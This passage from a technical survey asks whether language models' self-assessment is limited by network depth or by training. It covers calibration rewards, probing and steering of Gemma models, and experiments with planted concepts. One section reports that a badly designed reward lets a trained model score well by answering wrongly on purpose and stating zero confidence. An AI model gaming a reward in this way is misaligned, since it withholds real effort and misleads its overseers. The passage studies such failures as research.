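Erasing the complete chain lowered accuracy by 82 points, so accuracy with the chain was at least 82%. Reserving the last quarter of the tokens for judging would therefore have lowered accuracy by at least 22 points. This probably overstates the loss, because a model prepared for a shorter limit could have reasoned more briefly. The model may also have already been using some of the last quarter for checking.

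The theorems on chain of thought assume that the model carries out every step correctly, but real models make mistakes, and longer checks give them more chances to do so. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state and found that unaided accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of 19 to 31. On a test with permutations, models reached 17% to 42% accuracy with written reasoning and 76% to 94% with external tools.

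A later judge also loses access to much of what happened while the model was answering. It can read the written answer from the bottom layer, but information the model did not write down can still only move up or to the right. If something first appears at layer p, the judge still has to meet the earlier condition

p + j ≤ L

however many tokens later it runs. In a 40-layer model, the numbers could look like this:

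| Information | Where it first appears | Layers left for a later judge |
|---|---|---|
| The written answer | input | 40 |
| Whether the model recognises a name | layer 12 | 28 |
| How far the answer leads its closest rival | layer 38 | 2 |
| The output of the top layer | layer 40 | 0 |

Suppose the model wrote "1912" after almost choosing "1913". The later pass that evaluates this answer has 40 layers to examine "1912", but the information that "1913" was a close alternative is available only near the top of the network. The later pass could recompute that information from the question, but this would again take 38 layers. If the model instead writes "1912, or possibly 1913", both dates are available from the first layer, and the later pass can use all its layers to compare them.

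## The view that training, not depth, causes the trade-off

A model could have all the layers and tokens it needs to judge its answers and still judge them badly because its training never rewarded it for judging well. Training could also create a trade-off by itself if a single reward covers both the answer and the stated confidence, since improving one may worsen the other. Several groups have argued this about reasoning models and tested it by changing the reward but not the architecture. They did not test whether a shortage of layers could also explain the trade-off, so the claim that depth has little to do with it is an inference from their results.

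### Rewarding only right answers

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then scores the same as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer scores 0 however sure the model was.

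This reward can also make the model's token probabilities more extreme. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, note that the expected reward for a question is the total probability of all the correct responses. A model can maximise this reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, and they argue that the model will then be just as certain on similar questions that it gets wrong. Their proof shows that concentrating the probability in this way does not lower the expected reward, but it does not show that this has to happen, because splitting the probability between two correct responses earns the same reward.

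In their experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. For confidence stated in words, it fell from 0.426 to 0.363 because the model got more answers right. But the AUROC of the stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.61 to 0.53, hardly better than chance, even though the number of layers had not changed.

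### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence c after its answer. The reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

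Saying 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains 0.24 if the answer is right and loses 0.56 if it is wrong, so it pays only if the model is right more than 70% of the time. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The best confidence is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by also giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that in this sense the calibration term does not reduce accuracy. However, the theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

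Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for training that rewarded only correct answers. Its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On mathematics, RLCR's accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%, and its ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

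The mathematics results also suggest that the network could judge its own answers better than RLCR alone trained it to. RLCR alone gave an AUROC of 0.67, while a separate model of the same size, trained to grade finished solutions, reached 0.78. RLCR matched that after a short warm-up on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. But the warm-up lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model forgot some of what it had learned.

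### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A badly designed confidence reward can encourage a model to give up. If the reward is only −(c − z)², the negative squared difference between the model's stated confidence and its correctness (1 or 0), a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

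Doubling the calibration term in RLCR's reward creates a subtler version of the problem. If an honest attempt has probability p of success, its best expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. An attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Under RLCR's own reward, the same attempt averages 0.09, which is more than the deliberately wrong answer earns.

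Tan and colleagues found the expected pattern on their version of HotpotQA:

| Questions | Right answers only | Calibration term doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |

The relative loss is largest on hard questions. The same pattern would also follow from the layer-budget argument, in which harder answers leave fewer layers for judging. But here a formula causes the pattern by making hard questions not worth attempting, so the pattern alone cannot show that a model is short of layers.

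Rewards that avoid this problem can still differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues arranged eight such rewards on a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident. The table shows the average penalty under four of them when a model with a 70% chance of being right misstates its confidence by 0.2.

| Reward, from the overconfident end | Says 0.9 | Says 0.5 |
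|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a confident mistake is heavily penalized. Three small models were mostly less overconfident when trained closer to the hybrid end of the spectrum. The exception was one model on a mathematics dataset, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results.

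In every group of questions, accuracy under RLCR's reward was at most about two percentage points lower than under the reward for right answers alone. Accuracy under the hybrid reward was usually close too. But on one mathematics dataset, the hybrid lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly. A reward with the right optimum is evidently not enough to protect accuracy during training.

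These results show that overconfidence can depend on the reward when depth is constant. They are weaker evidence about discrimination, because a model can correct its average confidence without learning which answers are wrong.

### Whether the two goals conflict

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why accuracy might fall. Let R(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 otherwise, and let φ(y) be the confidence that goes with it. One gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, makes right responses more likely. If the model is overconfident, the other gradient makes confident responses less likely. To see whether the two directions agree, they calculate their inner product, which is negative when the directions conflict:

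inner product = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

Here ℓ is the calibration loss. Its derivative is positive for an overconfident model, because more confidence increases the error. Ma and colleagues assume that right responses tend to be more confident than wrong ones, so the covariance is positive too. The product is then negative, so a step that improves calibration reduces accuracy.

Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with confidence 0.95, and half are wrong, with confidence 0.85. Its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.50. If the model can lower its average confidence only by changing how often it gives each response, it has to give the wrong ones more often.

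But this derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, although accuracy also changes. If accuracy rises to 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.91 and the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31, so the change serves both goals. It also reduces RLCR's total calibration penalty, which is 0.0025 for each right response and 0.7225 for each wrong one. The proof therefore does not explain why RLCR would lower accuracy.

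The way training assigns credit is a more plausible cause. The standard algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the average of its group. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly four times, stating a confidence of 0.9 three times and 0.1 once. Under RLCR, the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.19, with an average of 0.79. The last response is below average, so training makes all of it less likely, including its correct reasoning.

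### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, called DCPO, rewards the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only when the answer is right. It rewards the confidence tokens for stating a value close to a target, which combines whether this response is right with the share of right answers in its group. If six of eight responses are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

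The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for models that all started from Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Right answers only, confidence stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. Since the network was the same, the number of layers cannot explain the difference.

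RLCR's disadvantage is less clear. It scored 3.9 points below the model trained on right answers alone, but that model lost 3 points when it had to state its confidence, which left RLCR only 0.9 points behind. RLCR did worse on two sets of AIME competition problems, which contain 30 problems each, and better on the other three benchmarks.

### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Two other groups have repeated the comparison. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested three models on mathematics, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B.

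| Study | Model | Right answers only | RLCR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
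| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |

Qwen3-8B appears three times, once with a large loss, once with a small loss and once with a gain. It had the same layers each time, so the variation must come from the training data, the training settings or the tests.

Lee and Lee recovered much of the largest loss by changing the reward. Their model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the reward is lower if the two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward is lower the more confident the model was in its reasoning. This change raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.7% and slightly improved its calibration.

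Wang and colleagues trace poor self-assessment to the confidence that models state before reinforcement learning begins. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses came with a confidence below 0.5. A model that almost never says 0.3 gets almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. If it has probability πᵢ of stating the value cᵢ, the training signal for that value is

πᵢ × (expected reward for cᵢ − average expected reward)

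If a model outputs a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of cases, the training signals for all confidence values add up to at most 0.04, however wrong 0.95 is. During RLCR training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved between a few high confidence values.

To broaden the range, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own responses with new confidence values attached. Each value was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning only when the answer was right. This preparation improved both the answers and the self-assessment after RLCR, without adding layers. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. Across five reinforcement learning methods, the preparation raised accuracy on mathematics by an average of 1.2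 points.

The same comparison gives less support to separate rewards. DCPO's accuracy was 64.7%, slightly below RLCR's, so the advantage Ma and colleagues found may depend on their settings.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The type of training matters as well as the reward. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. They used the probability of the token that names the chosen option as the model's confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the results were:

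| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.30 | 80.5% | 0.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.07 | 81.3% | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.24 | 83.8% | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with corrected confidence | 73.7% | 0.16 | 82.4% | 0.11 |

The supervised models answered with a single token, while the others reasoned in writing first. The models with the fewest serial steps were therefore the best calibrated, the opposite of what we would expect if too few steps caused miscalibration. But the models differed in both training and number of steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. It also doesn't measure discrimination.

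Yaldiz and colleagues found that the probability of a reasoning model's final token is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. They replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option 92% to 100% of the time and still gave it a probability close to 1. The final token apparently just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, much as He and colleagues found when they shuffled the sentences of written reasoning. Its probability therefore reflects how clearly the text states an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

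Ordinary reinforcement learning had hardly any cautious responses to reinforce, because between 95% and nearly 100% of the 64 responses sampled per question gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99. The corrected version trains the final token separately, with a target of equal probability for every option after a wrong answer. This reduced calibration error on all four datasets and mostly preserved accuracy, although the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

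### When learning to judge improves answers

If answering and judging competed for a limited resource, training a model only to judge should make it worse at answering, or at least not better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one version of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right, with no reward for solving the problems.

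| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Both in every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 28.5% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 37.2% |

Across six benchmarks, models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems on average as models trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens, averaging 1,152 instead of 4,458. Training models to solve problems improved their judging much less. When the 1.5B models graded another model's solutions, the one trained to solve was right 46% of the time, the same as before training, and the one trained to judge was right 62%.

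One likely reason is that a model writes out reasoning when it judges a solution, so learning to judge also gives it practice in mathematics. But the benefit was uneven. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 7B model scored 11.7% after learning to judge and 18.1% after learning to solve.

At 7B, combining the two goals in every training step lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while alternating between them raised it by 1.4. The smaller models did not lose accuracy under either schedule. This fits the idea that mixed training signals can interfere with each other even when the abilities are compatible.

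### What would separate training from depth

If a conflict disappears when training separates the objectives, a fixed shortage of layers can't have caused it, because the number of layers hasn't changed. This is good evidence that depth didn't cause the losses that Ma and colleagues and Chen and colleagues removed. But we can infer little from it about a single forward pass, because these models write long chains of thought. Damani and colleagues' model wrote an average of 249 tokens per response on HotpotQA, so it wasn't short of serial steps.

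Their experiment also shows that training and extra steps can contribute in different ways. When the RLCR model left out its written analysis of uncertainty, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Without calibration training, ECE was 0.37 without the analysis and 0.34 with it, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. But the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21 with the analysis and 0.23 without it, and 0.23 is barely better than the 0.236 it would get by always stating its average accuracy. The extra tokens may have helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the part of self-assessment most likely to need depth.

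Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, come closer to testing a single pass. They trained ten models to predict, before answering and without any written reasoning, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. Predictions read from the end of the network had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.55 for those read from the middle, although the training objective and the number of trainable parameters were the same. More layers seem to help, or the later layers contain information that the earlier ones lack. But the training left the models unable to answer questions, so the experiment could not measure how much accuracy they would lose by assessing themselves better.

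A test of that cost would have to train one network to produce the answer and the confidence in the same pass. The task of tracking rearrangements of five cups would suit it, because its serial difficulty is easy to control. By the earlier estimate, giving two of eight layers to judging would cut the number of rearrangements a model can follow from about 110 to 64. Researchers could measure the actual loss and then change one thing at a time:

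| Change | If layers are scarce | If the training signals interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Add layers | loss shrinks | loss remains |
| Alternate the two objectives instead of mixing them | loss remains | loss shrinks |
| Let the model write its answer before judging it | loss shrinks | loss remains |

They would also need to try wider layers, since too little room in the residual stream could also cause a loss. The network would have to learn both tasks together, because a small output added to a frozen model cannot affect its answers. They should calculate AUROC separately for each list length, so that a model can't score well just by counting the rearrangements.

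## Where in the layers and tokens self-assessment forms

If a model judges its answer in the same forward pass that produces it, signs of the judgement should appear at the position that produces the answer, in layers above the one where the answer is determined. If the model judges its answer only while processing later tokens, the signs should appear at those later positions and could begin in much lower layers. Researchers can look for these signs by changing the model's activations at one layer and position and observing whether its self-assessment changes.

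### How Gemma 3 rates its answers

The most detailed study of this kind is Google DeepMind's *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked how confident it was. The model had to reply with only a confidence category, so it could not reason in writing first. Its ratings were reasonably good, with an expected calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

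A model could compute its confidence only when it has to state it, or it could compute an estimate earlier and store it. The newline right after the answer helps distinguish the two, because at that position the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If changing the activations there affects the rating, the model must already have stored something about its confidence.

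The researchers first steered the model by adding a direction to its residual stream. This direction was the difference between the activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

| Position | Does steering change the rating? | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer, which produces the first answer token | no | – |
| Newline after the answer | yes | 21–25 |
| Position after the newline | no | – |
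| Final colon, which produces the rating | yes | 30–35 |

Steering also worked at the last token of the answer. But the vector there represents part of the answer as well, so Kumaran and colleagues focused on the newline.

They then replaced the answer's tokens with averages. This left the model unable to judge the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original vector at the newline brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the original vector at the final colon brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only from about layer 30. In a third experiment, they replaced the newline's vector with an average over confident and unconfident answers, which partly disrupted the ratings.

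These results don't show whether the newline stores the model's confidence or the answer's content, so the researchers swapped newline vectors between questions. When a confident answer received the vector from an unconfident one, the confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between two equally confident answers had much less effect.

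Finally, they blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, mostly in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the final colon's access to the newline changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant position. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored estimate instead of reading the answer again. With the original prompt, blocking the link between the newline and the final colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than 100 tokens between them.

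The route starts at the answer tokens and moves through later layers and token positions. It reaches the newline by about layer 25 and the final colon by about layer 35, then continues to the top layer. Once the model has written the answer, judging it and stating the result take at most 62 layers in sequence, the same limit as for producing any other token.

This result favours the view that later tokens supply the missing steps, although the model needs very few of these tokens and writes no reasoning. The model has little else to compute at the newline, so judging the answer there takes no layers away from producing it. The result also gives some support to the view that judging needs little depth, since the estimate is usable after 40% of the layers.

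Producing an answer and judging it could still compete for layers within one pass. If judging takes 25 layers once the answer is available, the answer would have to settle by layer 37 to leave enough room. Hu's logit-lens measurements on other models suggest that many tokens settle later than that. But judging may need fewer than 25 layers. Some of them probably assemble the answer's tokens into a name or a date, which would be unnecessary if the model could judge its internal representation of the answer directly.

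### First-order and second-order confidence

The distinction between first-order and second-order confidence comes from research on decisions in humans and animals. First-order confidence is read from the signal that chose the answer, while second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation.

Suppose a model gives "1912" a probability of 0.5 and "1913" 0.3, and always writes the most probable answer. It writes "1912", with a first-order confidence of 0.5. Checking that answer against the same probabilities will always favour "1912". A separate evaluation of "1912" alongside the question could favour "1913" and so identify the first answer as a mistake. Similarly, people can fail to recall a name but recognise that the one they have just said is wrong.

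In this sense, only second-order confidence can detect an error. Low first-order confidence can still indicate that an error is likely, because a leading answer with a probability of 0.3 is more likely wrong than right. But first-order confidence cannot indicate that a different answer is more likely to be correct than the one selected.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma's confidence ratings are second-order. The model produces the first answer token at the colon before the answer, so if the ratings came from the signal that selected the answer, interventions at the colon should affect the ratings. Steering, restoring and averaging at that position had no effect. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the newline explained 38% at layer 40.

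### Catching and correcting errors

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, label each answer correct or incorrect, and then answer again. They always selected the model's most probable token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would therefore reject about eight of the 24 or 25 wrong ones and one or two right ones.

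Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), while the model's stated confidence reached 0.74. A probe at the newline reached 0.89 in one analysis and 0.96 in another, so information that predicts the verdict was present before the model read the instruction to check its answer. However, the probe's scores measure how well it predicts the model's verdict, and two thirds of the verdicts on wrong answers were mistaken.

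The newline also contained some information about which errors the model could repair. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The model's outputs did not predict which changes would succeed, but the probe did so slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61.

To find out which positions matter for catching errors, the researchers again replaced the answer's tokens with averages. This almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring one vector at a time had these effects:

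| Restored position | Layer with the largest effect | Share of the ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | about 100% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | about 107% |

Yet replacing only the newline's vector with an average did no harm at any layer. Replacing only the last answer token's vector did severe harm up to the middle layers, and at layer 27 replacing both did more harm than replacing the answer token's alone. The newline can supply the evaluation but isn't necessary, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of it.

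The extra positions after an answer evidently help, since Gemma corrected some errors without writing any reasoning. But the errors it missed are not good evidence of a shortage of layers, because the same network separated right answers from wrong ones much better when the wrong ones came from elsewhere. On a scale where 0 means no separation, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 with plausible wrong answers from another source and 5.08 with unrelated ones. Its own errors are probably harder to detect because whatever made an answer seem right the first time also affects the check.

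### Correctness and commitment

An internal state that predicts a model's verdicts so well might represent the model's willingness to stand by an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

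Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the difference in AUROC averaged 0.16. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable difference. The pattern also held in reasoning models, which wrote out their thinking before answering.

The difference alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, confidence predicts abstention perfectly even if it predicts correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models that did not reason in writing, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

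Probes on Gemma 4 31B showed the same contrast inside the network:

| Position of the probe | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Just after the answer | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The model had not yet seen the request to decide. The two probes' directions in activation space were almost exactly perpendicular, so the state after the answer does not represent correctness and commitment as one quantity.

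These findings affect how to interpret the first study of Gemma 3. The newline's activations explained much more of the stated confidence than token probabilities did, but the additional information need not have been about correctness. The answer's average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the stated confidence, at 0.71. A model may need second-order evaluation to reject its own choice, but in these tests such evaluation was no better overall than token probability at identifying errors.

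Of the three studies, the commitment study is the hardest to explain by a lack of depth. Its correctness probe stopped improving at about layer 30, although many layers remained, and did no better than the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. More layers would not help if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the error. Kumaran suggests that training may reward signals that regulate caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness. That would suggest that training causes the problem, but he did not compare models before and after such training.

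### Confidence in the middle layers

Probes can also show how the information changes from layer to layer. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters. One set used activations recorded when the model was asked, before it answered, how likely it was to succeed. Another used activations recorded when it was asked about the finished answer.

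Kale also trained a third kind of predictor, which used only activations from before the answer but learned to reproduce the later probe's estimates. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Questions | Before the answer | Before, trained on later estimates | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Reading the answer helped, but most of the separation was possible without it. This fits the idea that a judge can run in parallel with the computation of the answer. But a predictor without access to the answer, like the judge that sorted questions by difficulty, can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

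The probes were best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. Kale concludes that the information is present before the model commits to its output. This suggests that judging does not need the network's full depth. The decline in the final layers also fits a weaker form of competition, in which preparing the next token leaves those layers less capacity for anything else.

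The exact location is uncertain because Kale probed only every eighth layer and averaged over models of different depths. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way up the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B but just over a third of the way up the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. The layer-by-layer comparison also measured calibration, not discrimination, so the decline near the output does not prove that information about errors disappears.

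### Planted concepts

Confidence is only one internal state that a model could monitor, and it is hard to study because researchers do not know the model's "true" confidence. Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He obtained a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might plant a thought in its network, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

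A response counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most capable models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials with no planted thought, it never reported one. Planting the concept about two thirds of the way up the network worked best.

When Lindsey injected concepts in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned them before it noticed them. In one response, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to describe its state as normal, wrote the word "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. One would expect this if the layers after the injection were enough for the model to turn the concept into a word but too few for it to recognise the concept as out of place. Once the word was written, the model could use all its layers to examine it on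 the next passes.

The example therefore fits two of the views, because depth limited what the model could detect within one pass and later tokens made up for it. However, concepts planted in very early layers also went undetected more often, even though plenty of layers remained. Lindsey points out that the best layer for planting a concept depends both on how that layer represents concepts, which differs from layer to layer, and on what the layers above it can do.

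### A detector that starts at layer 45

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated what produces such reports in Gemma 3 27B. They planted 500 concepts and measured how often the model detected them. Separately, they began the model's reply with a claim of detection and measured how often it could name the concept. The model was best at detecting concepts planted in middle layers, but naming improved towards the top layers, where a planted concept can become the next word almost directly.

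Detection involved two groups of features, which are patterns of activity inside the MLPs. The first group, called gates, lies in layers 45 to 61 and promotes the answer "No" by default. The second group, called evidence carriers, is most common just above the layer where the concept enters. Evidence carriers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Setting the most important gates back to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

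The MLP in layer 45 mattered most for detecting a planted concept. Replacing its output with the average from runs without a planted concept reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The same layer mattered most whether the concept was planted at layer 29 or layer 37, so planting it earlier did not make the check happen earlier.

A model can fail to detect something that appears after the layers that check for it, even if the network has enough layers to represent and check it. A concept planted at layer 50 comes after the most important part of the detector, although 12 layers remain. In *The Validation Gap*, the digit-checking heads similarly came before the layers that computed the correct sum.

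Post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text, seems to create this machinery. The base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, reported a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers could examine each stage of training in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Training it to imitate good responses did not produce reliable detection, which first appeared after direct preference optimisation, where a model is trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

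Small changes to the finished Gemma model also had large effects. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false reports. Neither change added layers, so depth cannot have been the main reason for the original low rate.

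That strongly supports the training view for planted concepts, but it is weaker evidence about a trade-off with answer quality. Macar and colleagues cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which training a model to detect steering made it worse at refusing requests. Better self-monitoring can evidently interfere with other trained behaviour, but refusing a request is a different ability from answering a question correctly.

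### Signals that fade before the output

A model can also detect something internally and fail to report it, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found with their Qwen model. They planted concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64 and stopped planting them before asking the model whether it had detected anything.

With the logit lens, they found that "yes" began to emerge at around layer 48. Its probability peaked at layers 58 to 62, approaching 100% under some prompts, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found similar suppression in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied detecting a concept, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in middle layers was often ten to 1,000 times as high as it was without a concept.

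In these cases the network had enough layers to form the signal, but the final layers weakened it, so adding layers at the top would not obviously have improved the report. Training is a plausible cause of the weakening, since developers often train models to deny having inner states, but neither experiment tested this.

The prompt also had a large effect. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues simply asked the model about a planted concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% when a concept had been planted and 0.2% when none had. After the model had read a text explaining how it might detect such changes, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same text made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate.

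Even meaningless Latin text raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 68% to 84% when the question was vaguer. The text gave the model more positions but no more serial depth, as the filler tokens did in the arithmetic experiments. It had little effect with more precise questions, so the gain may have come from the wording rather than from extra computation.

### What the models detect

A correct report of a planted concept does not show how much of its own state the model can detect. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models often detected a disturbance but named the wrong concept. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

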